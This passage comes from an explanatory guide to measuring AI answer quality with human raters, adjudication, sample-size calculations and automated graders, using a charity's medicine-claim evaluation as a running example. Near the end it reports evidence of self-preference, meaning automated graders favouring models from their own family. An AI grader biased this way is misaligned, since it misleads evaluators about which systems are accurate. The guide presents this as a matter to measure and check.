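These figures can't show that the discussions reached the right answer, because Krause and colleagues used the agreed grades as the standard. But the specialists found some clear mistakes. Dust on a camera lens had looked like tiny lesions in many of the photographs. Some specialists had also been counting deposits up to twice as far from the centre of the retina as the protocol allowed. After noticing this, they rechecked every photograph it might have affected, including those they had agreed on.

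*Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) compared voting and discussion more fairly. Two separate panels judged the same 1,100 chest X-rays, with three radiologists from each panel reading each image. If a method gives dependable labels, two panels using it should reach the same answers.

The radiologists first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in writing on a website without knowing one another's names. Two rounds of discussion resolved 88% of the disagreements within panels. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha between two individual radiologists and between the two panels under three methods.

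| Finding | Individuals | Majority vote | Any one of three | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

For fractures and fluid, discussion worked clearly better than voting, but it made little difference for the other four findings. A small fracture is easy to miss but easy to recognise once a colleague points it out. This is probably why panels agreed just as well without discussion when a fracture was recorded if any one radiologist reported it. With fluid, the radiologists saw the same thing but disagreed about how much of it mattered, so they had to agree on a threshold.

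Agreement within a panel didn't guarantee the right answer. In one case of a possible collapsed lung, discussion led the two panels to opposite conclusions. Duggan and colleagues had no CT scans to show which panel was right, so their study measures only whether the labels are reproducible.

If one rater finds a leaflet that clearly contradicts a claim about a medicine, she can copy out the passage and the others will see the problem at once. Similarly, in Duggan and colleagues' study, one radiologist measured a heart and convinced two doubtful colleagues that it was enlarged.

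People can also defer to a group for worse reasons. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), annotators labelled sentences for prejudice against autistic people. They felt less confident calling a sentence "not ableist" in front of the group, so they chose "unrelated" instead. Half of them had used a middle category, "ableist but not anti-autistic", when working alone, but the group never used it. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* estimates that adding a second radiologist and a consensus discussion would have found 37 more cancers than one radiologist alone. It also describes a cancer that the first reader had flagged but that was dismissed in the discussion.

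### The two-point rule

Evaluators who use a numerical scale have to decide which disagreements are worth discussing. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) studied AI advice that offers comfort in place of practical help. They both scored 4,134 answers from 18 models without knowing which model wrote each one. One of their scales ran from 0, for an answer where reassurance did not replace any help, to 3, for an answer that was nearly all reassurance.

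Under their rule, two scores that differ by at least two points go to joint review. The raters reread the notes on the scenario and exchange scores and written reasons. They then agree on a final score, which can be one that neither had given, and write down why they chose it. They may not discuss any scores until both have finished working alone. One-point differences don't go to review, but the raters look for patterns in them, such as one person always being stricter.

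This saves time, but it can miss disagreements that affect the result. Ariel and Laban counted an answer as a failure if its average score was at least 2. If one rater gives a 1 and the other a 2, they disagree about whether the answer failed, but the rule doesn't trigger a review. The table shows how much the failure rate depends on how the scores are combined.

| An answer fails if | Failure rate |
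|---|---|
| Both raters score it 2 or more | 7.2% |
| The average is 2 or more | 7.8% |
| Either rater scores it 2 or more | 15.5% |

The ranking of the 18 models hardly changed between the three methods, so any of them would do for choosing a model. But a developer who had promised a failure rate below 10% would meet that promise under two of the methods and miss it under the third. Evaluators can fix this by also reviewing every pair of scores that falls on opposite sides of the pass mark.

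The published rates also seem to be based on the original scores instead of the ones agreed in joint review. If only one rater gives a score of 2 or higher, the average can reach 2 only when the scores are 1 and 3. Those pairs should have gone to review, but they still account for the difference between 7.2% and 7.8%.

### What the adjudicator should see

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) shows how adjudication can favour the systems being tested. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged two sets of news summaries that people had already labelled for unsupported statements. If either model disagreed with the original label, two of the researchers reviewed the case. They could see the original label and both models' verdicts and reasons.

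When both models contradicted the original label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 71% of cases in one dataset and 87% in the other. Many of the original labels may well have been wrong. But the reviewers had read arguments from the models and none from the original raters, so persuasion could explain some of their decisions.

If the reviewers still disagreed after talking, a vote among five labels decided: the original label, the two reviewers' labels and the two models' verdicts. When the models gave the same verdict, it always got at least three of the five votes, so the models' verdicts helped decide whether those same verdicts were right. The researchers also accepted every original label that both models agreed with, so they couldn't find mistakes that people and models had both made.

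The charity's adjudicator should see the claim, the context needed to understand it and the passages the raters copied from their sources. She shouldn't know which assistant made the claim or which rater gave which label, since she might defer to the pharmacist. The charity can still use the raters' known accuracy to decide which claims to send her. She should record her own label before she reads the raters' reasons, as Cecil and Freedman's medical experts did, and then explain her final decision in writing.

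### Measuring agreement before adjudication

Agreement measured after raters revise their labels can greatly overstate their reliability. In *DeliChess* (2026), 12 trainee annotators labelled remarks from group discussions of chess puzzles. Their average kappa with the reference answers was 0.494 at first, and 0.884 after they had seen those answers and revised their labels. The paper warns against treating the second figure as reliability, because it mainly measures how readily the annotators changed their answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports agreement on labels that annotators finalised after discussion, and notes that these figures don't measure independent reliability.

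### Leaving a claim unresolved

An adjudicator who has to choose "true" or "false" will sometimes guess. The charity already records uncheckable claims as unresolved, and the adjudicator should have the same option when, for example, trials conflict or a tablet's strength is missing. *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement* (2024) similarly gives an item a definite label only if at least 70% of raters agree, and otherwise gives it a label that records the disagreement.

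Suppose the charity's raters agreed that two claims were false and disagreed about 20. The adjudicator finds that seven of the 20 are false, ten are true and three are unresolved. The charity then has nine false claims among the 197 with a definite label, or 4.6%. If all three unresolved claims turned out to be false, the figure would be 6%. That range is narrow enough for most purposes, and reporting it is more honest than guessing the three labels.

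### Adjudication and real disagreement

Some researchers object that adjudication makes labels look more certain than they are. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) argues that people whose experience matters most to a task may be rare among crowdworkers, so a majority vote will nearly always go against them. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) reviews earlier studies in which raters often disagreed because the cases were open to debate. In one study, better guidelines and closer checks on workers couldn't settle the ambiguous cases.

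This objection to recording only one label is strong when people are judging offensiveness or harm, and evaluators should also keep the full spread of ratings in those cases. It is weaker for facts. The claim that it is safe to take methotrexate every day for arthritis is false even if one rater in five believes it.

Factual disputes can still contain useful information. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each chatbot reply, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the replies. An automated grader matched the winning label more often when more of the five had chosen it. The winning labels alone don't show which replies were hard to judge.

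Combining human labels can also make an automated grader look better without changing the grader. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared AI models' labels with those of individual people and with the majority vote of three people. The texts, instructions and AI labels were the same in both comparisons, but the models generally agreed more closely with the majority vote.

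The charity should therefore keep the earlier labels when it records the final one. For each claim, it can store both raters' labels and reasons, the adjudicator's label and reason, and the version of the rubric they used. Without the reviewers' notes, nobody could tell from Cecil and Freedman's final entry on the cystic fibrosis diet that the two reviewers had disagreed about calories.

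## Rating errors, sample size and what to report

After adjudication, the charity had nine false claims among the 197 with a definite label. Suppose six came from assistant A's 98 claims and three from B's 99. A's error rate would be 6.1%, about twice B's 3.0%, but the charity couldn't yet say which assistant is more accurate. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from B's error rate being about 3 points higher than A's to about 10 points lower, and it doesn't account for any errors in the labels.

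### How rating errors shrink the gap

Raters miss some false claims and wrongly reject some true ones, so the error rate they measure is

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first part is the false claims they catch. The second is the true claims they mark false by mistake.

Suppose 10% of A's claims and 5% of B's are really false, and the charity's labels have a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. A's measured rate is 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90, or 11.5%. B's is 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95, or 8.25%. A still looks worse, but the gap is 3.25 points instead of 5. When the labels have the same sensitivity and specificity for both assistants, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.65 here.

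It takes more claims to detect a smaller gap. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of claims they need from each assistant is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the measured rates, and 7.85 follows from the choice of 80% and 5%.

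| Accuracy of the labels | A's measured rate | B's measured rate | Claims needed from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10% | 5% | 430 |
| Sensitivity 0.70, specificity 0.95 | 11.5% | 8.25% | 1,320 |
| Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.95 | 13.5% | 9.25% | 870 |
| Sensitivity 0.70, specificity 0.99 | 7.9% | 4.45% | 760 |

Raising specificity by 4 points helps more than raising sensitivity by 20, because most claims are true and even a few false alarms per hundred true claims produce many wrong labels. Having a second person check every "false" label may therefore do the most to improve the charity's comparison of assistants. Sensitivity matters more if the charity mainly wants to find dangerous errors.

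The charity has only 100 claims from each assistant. Even with perfect labels, it would have about a 27% chance of detecting a difference between true error rates of 10% and 5%. With the less accurate labels, the chance falls to about 12%. If B's true error rate is 5%, A's would have to be about 17% for the charity to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with perfect labels, and about 26% with the less accurate ones. The charity could use the 200 claims to identify a very bad assistant, but not to determine which of two fairly good ones is better.

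Published studies have the same problem. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* tested five chatbots with 61 questions about a common vaginal condition. All five gave some unsafe or potentially misleading content. The study didn't detect an overall difference in safety, but its confidence intervals were wide, and it rightly doesn't conclude that the chatbots are equally safe.

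### Correcting the measured rates

If the charity knows how accurate its labels are, it can work backwards:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For A, this gives (0.115 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.65, or 10%. On average, the correction enlarges the measured gap to its true size, but it widens the confidence interval by the same factor, so the charity still needs 1,320 claims from each assistant.

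The correction is also sensitive to small errors in specificity. If the charity mistakenly put specificity at 0.93 instead of 0.95, it would estimate A's error rate at 7.1% and B's at 2.0%. A's error rate would then seem more than three times B's, when it is actually twice B's.

### When the errors depend on the assistant

So far, we have assumed that the labels are equally accurate for both assistants. If they aren't, rating errors can exaggerate the gap between the assistants or even reverse it. The table keeps the true rates at 10% and 5% and sensitivity at 0.70, and changes only the specificity.

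| Specificity for A | Specificity for B | A's measured rate | B's measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 11.5% | 8.25% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 16.0% | 8.25% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 11.5% | 13.0% |

In the middle row, raters are too suspicious of A, which widens the gap to 7.75 points. In the last row, they are too suspicious of B, which makes the better assistant look worse.

Raters' error rates can differ between assistants when raters recognise an assistant they dislike, but also when blinding works perfectly. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers caught a smaller share of the errors in assertive texts than in cautious ones. Suppose 8% of each assistant's claims are false, but raters catch only half of A's false claims, because A writes confidently, and 80% of B's. If they also wrongly mark 5% of each assistant's true claims as false, the measured error rate would be 8.6% for A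 and 11.0% for B.

Collecting more claims would only make the charity more certain of the wrong answer. It has to measure the raters' accuracy separately for each assistant instead. To estimate sensitivity to within about 10 percentage points either way, a pharmacist would need around 80 false claims from each assistant. Only 5% of B's claims are false, so she would have to check about 1,600 at random to find that many, which would amount to doing the whole evaluation herself. Planting errors in claims written in each assistant's style would take less work, although raters may find planted errors easier or harder to spot than real ones.

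### Claims from the same answer

The sample-size formula also assumes that each claim is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose an assistant confuses hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, with hydralazine, which treats high blood pressure. That one mistake may lead to false claims about what the drug does, who should take it and how much to take.

If each answer supplies m claims, and ρ measures how alike claims from one answer are (0 for unrelated, 1 for always all true or all false), then

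effective number of claims = actual number ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If A's 100 claims came from 20 answers, with five claims each and a ρ of 0.2, they would give only as much information as about 56 independent claims. The 1,320 claims in the earlier calculation would become nearly 2,400. The charity can avoid most of this loss by asking more questions and taking fewer claims from each answer.

The charity can recover some precision by asking both assistants the same questions. A hard question tends to lower both assistants' scores, so the charity can take the difference between their scores on each question and average those differences. When it bootstraps a confidence interval, it should resample whole questions, each with both assistants' answers, instead of single answers.

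Chatbots often answer the same question differently. Asking each question five times shows how much an assistant's answers vary, but 20 questions asked five times still give a sample of 20, not 100. The charity should average the scores for each question, then treat each question as one unit.

### The same raters on many items

Ratings from the same person are also correlated, because someone who is strict about one claim is probably strict about the next. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when researchers ignore this. It uses real ratings to simulate two AI models, one that matches human raters and a worse one with 30% of its responses changed at random. It then calculates a p-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the models were equally good.

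A simulation drew 5,000 ratings from DICES-350. The p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation picked new raters for each conversation, and 0.045, just below the usual limit of 0.05, when it kept the same raters throughout, as in the real project.

The effect was larger for a set of social media comments that small groups of people had rated in batches of 20. When the simulation kept those groups together, the budget needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 ratings to 2,500, though for some other measures it only doubled. Pandita and colleagues tried only a few fixed budgets, so the true increase for accuracy could be anywhere from about twofold to tenfold.

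If the charity wants its conclusion to hold for raters in general, it needs more than two of them.

### More claims or more raters per claim

With a fixed budget, the charity can have many claims labelled once or fewer claims labelled several times. Several recent studies favour more raters per claim. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated numerical ratings based on real datasets and found that even 5 to 10 ratings per item were too few for many common measures. For the same total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item could give more repeatable results than collecting fewer per item across more items.

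In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the work to labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic". They found that 1,000 ratings in total, and often far fewer, could be enough to compare two models reliably, nearly always with more than ten raters per item. This was enough for at least one measure in each dataset, but not for every measure a team might want to use.

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, explain that the best split between items and raters depends on the measure. Adding items usually helps more than adding raters when checking whether a model matches people's majority vote, but capturing the range of people's opinions requires more raters.

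These studies mainly used ratings of toxic comments, offensive posts and unsafe chatbot replies. The charity should therefore follow their advice to recruit many raters when it wants to find out how people react to the word "addicts". When it checks facts, extra raters help only if they make the final label more accurate.

The table compares three ways of labelling the charity's claims. It assumes that each rater has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, that raters make mistakes independently, and that the true error rates are still 10% and 5%. Each label still costs $2.50, and a pharmacist, who spends five minutes on each disputed claim, still costs $130 an hour.

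| Method | Measured rates | Claims needed from each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 11.5% and 8.25% | 1,320 | $6,600 |
| Majority vote of three | 8.5% and 4.6% | 630 | $9,500 |
| Two raters and a pharmacist who is always right | 9.3% and 4.8% | 500 | $6,200 |

A majority vote produces more accurate rates than one rater but costs more, because each claim needs three labels. Two raters with an adjudicator do best here, though pharmacists can make mistakes. If the charity chooses single labels, it should still have a second rater label some of the claims to measure agreement.

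### What to disclose

A reader can't judge any of this from a percentage alone. The charity could publish its details in a short table like this one, which combines the figures from the running example with invented details.

| Detail | What the charity could write |
|---|---|
| Raters | Two trained non-specialists with no ties to either company, recruited by public advertisement and paid $2.50 per label |
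| Information hidden | Assistant names; raters saw each claim and the sentence it came from |
| Instructions | Version 3 of the rubric, published in full |
| Labels per claim | Two, made separately |
| Agreement | 90% of labels matched; agreement on "false" was 0.17 (95% interval 0 to about 0.4) |
| Adjudication | A blinded pharmacist ruled on 20 disputed claims |
| Exclusions | Three claims unresolved; 23 opinions removed before labelling, 14 from A and 9 from B |
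| Data | Every claim, both raters' labels and the final label, in a spreadsheet |

The charity should report how it paid raters, because people paid per label have a reason to hurry. It should also list any claims it excluded, since removing an assistant's doubtful claims can improve its score. If it also scored helpfulness or policy compliance, it should report agreement between raters for each, along with the results of any test of its blinding.

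Raw labels let other people recalculate the agreement, try another rule for settling disputes and account for claims that came from the same answer. The charity should replace each rater's name with a code and use that code throughout, so that others can tell whether low ratings come from strict raters or weak answers.

### STREAM, CHART and the Human Evaluation Datasheet

Researchers have written several standards for this kind of disclosure. One of them, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), covers AI developers' reports on whether their models could help somebody misuse chemistry or biology. A report can meet each of its criteria at a minimum level or earn full credit.

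*Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025) introduces CHART, which covers studies like the charity's. Its developers first reviewed 137 studies of chatbots' health advice and found that fewer than 40% reported basics such as the date of the test or the number of prompts. They then surveyed 531 people and convened a 48-member panel to agree on a 39-point checklist.

| Detail | STREAM | CHART |
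|---|---|---|
| Raters' qualifications | Minimum | Asks for "characteristics" |
| Number of raters | Full credit | Yes |
| Recruitment | Full credit | Not mentioned |
| Whether raters were blinded | Minimum | Yes |
| Raters per item | Full credit | Not mentioned |
| Agreement | High or not for the minimum; a statistic for full credit | Not mentioned |
| How raters settled disagreements | Full credit | Not mentioned |
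| Sample size | Number of items | How researchers chose it |
| AI answers | One example | All of them |

Under CHART, researchers should describe how they evaluated the answers. A careful team would include agreement and adjudication in that description, but a team could meet all 39 points without reporting how often its raters agreed. STREAM covers the raters better than CHART does, but it is weaker on the answers and the choice of sample size. Neither requires researchers to disclose raters' pay or give a confidence interval for agreement.

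The Human Evaluation Datasheet, a questionnaire by Anastasia Shimorina and Anya Belz for research on language technology, fills some of these gaps. It asks whether raters were paid, how researchers recruited and trained them, and how closely their scores for each quality matched other raters' scores and their own earlier ones.

McCaslin and colleagues also provide sample text for developers to imitate. In one invented example, three experts grade each answer and disagree on 23% of the questions. They discuss each disagreement for 15 minutes and drop the 7% they can't resolve. A reader can tell from this description that the method probably loses some of the hardest answers. STREAM assesses only the quality of the reporting, so a developer can get full credit for describing a poor evaluation honestly. If some details would be dangerous to publish, the developer can show them to an independent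 organisation and publish its statement instead.

### How well developers and researchers comply

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria they summarise. None met the other seven, which include providing a sample question. The reporting on individual tests met far fewer criteria than this combined total suggests. For example, OpenAI's account of one set of long-form questions about biological risks met 8 of 22 applicable criteria.

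The developers had published these reports before STREAM existed, so the results are a baseline, not a measure of compliance. All three researchers had helped write the standard. They reduced the risk of misreading a report by having two people assess most tests separately and by inviting the developers to object.

In one of their cases, OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer. When the test's makers used a harder version, in which a model must pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who didn't know which version OpenAI had used could have concluded that the new model was no better at virology.

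Some medical researchers have begun to use CHART. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* includes a completed CHART checklist as a supplement. The checklist makes the details easier to find, but readers still have to decide whether the methods were good enough.

### The BMJ Open audit

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) the same 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject rated the 250 answers. They classed 30% as somewhat problematic and 19.6% as highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026). *BMJ Open* published the audit in April 2026, and its publisher, BMJ, emphasised in its announcement that half the answers were problematic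 (*Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete*, 2026).

CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* explains that the researchers wrote the prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice. The finding that half the answers were poor therefore doesn't show how often ordinary users get a bad answer. It is also old, because all five companies' models have changed since February 2025.

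The audit is too small to rank the chatbots. ScienceAlert reports that experts judged 58% of Grok's answers problematic, compared with 52% of ChatGPT's and 50% of Meta AI's. With 50 answers per chatbot, the 95% confidence interval is about 44% to 71% for Grok and 39% to 65% for ChatGPT. If the answers were independent, researchers would need more than 1,000 from each chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 6 points. Comparing the chatbots question by question would reduce the number needed, but probably not to 50.

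The overall figure is less precise than a sample of 250 answers suggests, because the answers cover only 50 questions. Treating every answer as independent gives an interval of about 43% to 56%. If the chatbots tended to go wrong on the same questions, with a ρ of 0.3, the interval would be about 40% to 59%.

Each subject had its own two experts, so if vaccine answers scored better than nutrition answers, the nutrition experts might have been stricter. Comparisons between chatbots are more reliable because the same two experts rated all five chatbots' answers in their subject.

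The reliability of the 49.6% figure also depends on whether the experts knew which chatbot they were rating, how often each pair agreed and how they settled on one label. Suppose the pairs had disagreed about whether an answer was problematic for one in five answers, and half of those answers were finally labelled problematic. Always using the stricter expert's label would have raised the total to about 60%, and always using the more lenient one would have lowered it to about 40%.

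## Using human labels to check automated graders

Even with a faultless pharmacist settling disputes, the charity would need human labels for about 500 claims from each assistant. An automated grader could label far more overnight for very little money, but the charity first has to find out how good its labels are. It could do so in five steps:

1. Several people separately label a random sample of claims.
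2. An adjudicator settles their disagreements, which fixes a reference label for each claim.
3. The charity splits the sample in two, keeping claims about the same question together.
4. It adjusts the grader's instructions until the grader does well on the first part, then tests it on the second.
5. For the second part, it reports how well people agreed with one another and how well the grader agreed with them, using the same statistic.

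Testing the grader on separate claims matters because its instructions can end up fitting the quirks of the claims used to write them. Measuring how often human raters agree with one another matters because a grader that agrees with them 80% of the time is doing well if their own agreement is 81%, but badly if it is 97%. The grader's labels should be compared with individual raters' labels as well as the reference labels, which usually contain fewer random errors.

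### Macro F1

Many studies of graders report macro F1. Suppose 20 of 200 test claims are false, and the grader marks 24 claims false, 12 of them correctly. Its precision for "false" is the share of its "false" labels that are right, 12 ÷ 24 or 0.50. Its recall, another name for sensitivity, is the share of false claims it found, 12 ÷ 20 or 0.60. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

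This gives 0.55 for "false", and the same calculation gives 0.94 for "true". Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, or 0.74. A grader that marked every claim "true" would also be right on 90% of claims, but its macro F1 would be only 0.47 because it would score 0 on "false".

### How closely graders match experts

For GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each comparison 1 if the AI's work won, 0 if the human professional's won and 0.5 for a tie. They measured agreement as 1 minus the difference between two scores. Agreement was 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between an automated grader and the experts. The gap is proportionally larger after accounting for chance. Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, which the experts beat by about 21 points and the grader by about 16.

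Those figures also leave out 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader often couldn't handle. It had no internet access, could run only Python code and struggled with sounds other than speech.

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested automated graders on Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria for a good answer. Two groups of physicians separately judged 11 AI models' answers to 250 cases, making 82,500 decisions per group. The first group had 90 physicians, mostly residents (doctors still in specialist training), and the second had 45 physicians who were more senior. Agreement between the two groups, measured by macro F1, averaged 0.772 across the 11 models. The table shows how three graders compared with each group.

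| Grader | Macro F1 with first group | Macro F1 with senior group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B after training on physicians' labels | 0.844 | 0.808 |

The trained grader agreed with each group better than the groups agreed with each other. This is possible because a model trained on many physicians' labels can learn what they have in common without learning each one's mistakes. The test was easier than it could have been, though. The answers came from models the grader hadn't seen in training, but they apparently covered the same 250 cases it was trained on, so it may already have learned how physicians applied those criteria.

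GPT-5.1 was also much stricter than the physicians, marking 36.9% of criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the two physician groups. Zheng and colleagues still made it their main grader, partly because it hadn't trained on their labels. Its scores may be useful for ranking models, but they understate how many criteria the models met by the physicians' standards.

In NewsBench, Wilde and colleagues compared automated graders' labels with labels that senior experts had adjudicated. The graders' macro F1 was 0.85 for whether an answer was politically neutral, but 0.69 for whether a claim was true. The experts also agreed with one another more about neutrality than about truth. Because the study used alpha to measure agreement among the experts and F1 to score the graders, it can't show whether a grader did better or worse than a typical expert.

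The claims test is also hard to apply to ordinary answers. Its published averages imply that the grader wrongly rejected about a quarter of the true claims. But when the researchers used the grader to compare AI models, it rejected fewer than 1% of GPT-5.5's claims. The true claims in the test must therefore have been much harder to judge than usual. The researchers chose the test claims so that 20% were false, which may have brought in more borderline cases.

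### RAND's comparison of five grading methods

A grader's instructions can matter as much as the model behind it. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, compared five ways of instructing a grader on four tasks that experts had already scored. The table shows GPT-4.1's average distance from the experts' scores, as a percentage of the scale. Lower is better, and a dash marks a combination the researchers didn't test.

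| Method | School essays | Biology answers | Ordering DNA | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt with the full rubric | 13.4% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| Rubric rewritten by an AI | 13.1% | 12.9% | 13.3% | 43.6% |
| One criterion at a time | – | 14.4% | 8.6% | – |
| Rubric split into weighted criteria | 13.6% | – | – | 23.5% |
| Instructions optimised by software | 20.2% | 12.2% | 18.8% | 46.9% |

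The plain rubric was best or nearly best on every task, so the charity should start with it. Dev and colleagues suspect that the optimising software did badly because its training examples were written by AI and didn't resemble the real answers. On harmful requests, the software did almost as well as the plain rubric with GPT-4.1 mini, but it made GPT-4.1 a far worse grader. Smaller models sometimes did better when given one criterion at a time, so the charity should test any change to the rubric on expert labels.

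The plain rubric cut the error by 9 to 25 percentage points on two of the tasks, compared with a weaker grader. In a small pilot, GPT-4.1 came closer to the experts' essay scores than three administrative assistants did, at less than a thousandth of the cost. The pilot doesn't show that GPT-4.1 can replace experts, because the study doesn't report how much the experts' scores differed from one another. The models were also old by 2026, and four of the five came from OpenAI.

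### Why matching human agreement isn't enough

A grader that agrees with people as often as they agree with one another may still be unfit to replace them if the human labels are noisy. In Mao's astronomy pilot, GPT-4.1 had a kappa of 0.26 with the professional annotators. This was higher than the two human raters' kappa of 0.17 with each other, but only because the raters agreed so little.

Agreement between automated graders would have been even more misleading. Two newer models, though from different companies, agreed with each other far more than with the professionals. A team that checked one model against the other would have thought its grader about three times as reliable as it appeared when checked against the human labels.

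Mao also tried a check that needs no human labels. He had GPT-4.1 grade each question using papers retrieved for a different question, which shouldn't have counted as follow-up research. The share of questions it marked as taken up by later researchers fell from 74% to 20%, but it should have fallen almost to zero. Comparisons between question-writing systems were more reliable. Three graders sometimes failed to find a difference between two systems, but none reversed the order.

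High agreement can also hide errors that favour one system. Suppose each of the charity's assistants makes 10 false claims in 100. The grader flags all 10 of A's false claims but also 10 of its true ones, and it flags none of B's claims. It judges 90% of each assistant's claims correctly, yet reports error rates of 20% for A and 0% for B. The charity should therefore measure the grader's errors separately for each assistant, as it should with human raters. Even physicians' agreement varied by system in Zheng and colleagues' study, from a macro F1 of 0.706 on Kimi K2.5's answers to 0.837 on DeepSeek V3.2's.

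A grader may favour a system built on the same or a related model, which researchers call self-preference. OpenAI's GDPval grader was a version of GPT-5, and it agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's stronger models. Some of this drop is expected, because experts also agree less with each other when the AI's work is hard to tell from a professional's. But the gap between the grader's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with each other was wider for OpenAI's models than for other companies' models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence of self-preference. Lower agreement doesn't show whether the grader favoured OpenAI's models, but comparing the win rates that experts and the grader gave each model would help show this.

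The same question arises in two of the 2026 studies. GPT-5.1 graded the ClinConsensus answers, and GPT-5.2 came first. The study's other grader, Qwen3-8B, belongs to the same Alibaba family as two of the models tested, and the researchers work at Alibaba. NewsBench's fact-checking grader used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 made the fewest false claims. That result may well be accurate, since the grader could look up evidence. Comparing the grader's judgments with experts' judgments separately for each model would help answer the question.

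### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal test of whether a model can replace a human rater. The test needs at least three human raters and about 50 to 100 items. Researchers leave out one rater at a time and check, for each item, whether the model or that rater agrees better with the others. The model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the raters.

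"Well enough" allows the model to do somewhat worse than a human rater because it costs less. Suppose the charity compares one rater and the model with the remaining raters on 100 claims. The rater agrees better with the others on 12 claims, the model does on 8, and they tie on 80, so the model is 4 percentage points behind. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 20 points when the raters are experts and 10 when they are crowdworkers. The model passes against this rater with the 20-point allowance but fails with the 10-point one, because 100 claims are too few to rule out a true gap of 10 points.

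The allowance is larger for experts because they cost more. But mistakes in expert work can also do more harm, so the charity may want a much smaller allowance if the raters are pharmacists.

Results depended on the task. In a set of skin images, every model passed on colour features, but they did poorly on shape features. None of the six models passed when choosing the better of two chatbot conversations.

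This test works best when the same people label every item, which is rare in large projects. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) remove that requirement in *AltRA-Test*. They repeatedly draw three human labels per item, replace one with the model's label and recalculate Krippendorff's alpha. Disagreement (1 minus alpha) may rise by at most a tenth. For example, if people's alpha is 0.60, the mixed group's alpha must be reliably above 0.56.

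Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Counting each model's best result from up to five kinds of prompt raised the total to 95, which is generous because each model had several chances. On the chatbot safety conversations in DICES-350, the human raters' alpha was 0.20, and replacing one human label with a model's lowered it to between 0.06 and 0.16 for ten of the eleven models.

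One set of photographs came with known answers. On that set, eight of the nine model-and-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. People were right on 94% of the photographs, so this is good evidence that the test works when people are mostly right. The test can't reveal mistakes that people and the model both make.

Omar and colleagues advise against using their test when the human raters' alpha is below 0.2, because even a model that labels at random can pass when alpha is below 0.1. The charity's raters had an alpha of 0.12 when few claims were false. The charity also has only two labels per claim, so it would have to add a rater and improve agreement before using the test.

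### Combining many automated labels with a few human ones

The charity doesn't have to choose between people and a grader. Prediction-powered inference uses a small human-labelled sample to correct a large automated one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the basic formula:

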